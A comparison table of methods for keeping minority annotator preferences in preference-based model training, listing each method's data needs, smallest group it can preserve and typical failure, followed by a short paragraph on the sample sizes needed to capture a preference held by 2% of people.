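| Method | Data needed | Smallest group it can keep | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORO | Labels, and group labels for validation | Larger than the discarded share ε | Discards preferences along with slips |
| Group-robust optimisation | Each annotator's group | Any recorded group with enough labels to estimate its error rate | Concentrates on a careless group |
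| Max–min with inferred groups, or PA-RLHF | Several labels from each annotator | Unknown, since the tests used groups of 20 to 30 people | Mistakes shared carelessness for a preference |
| Belief lists | Many answers to each question | One that appears regularly in samples of those answers | Merges or invents beliefs that fit the data equally well |
| Personalised rewards | Several labels from each user | One person | Turns a slip into a preference |
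| Soft labels | Several labels per pair | One annotator on a pair | Keeps slips and loses who disagreed |
| FGD-Align | Several graded judgements per pair | About a quarter of a pair's annotators, and these get only 7% of the weight | Nearly ignores a lone dissenter |

None of these methods can recover preferences missing from the data. If 2% of people hold a preference, a random sample of 60 annotators will include about one of them on average, and has a 30% chance of including none. To get 30 annotators who hold the preference, a developer would have to recruit about 1,500 people at random, or look for people likely to hold it. Targeted recruitment is cheaper, but the developer must then reweight the labels before estimating how common the preference is.
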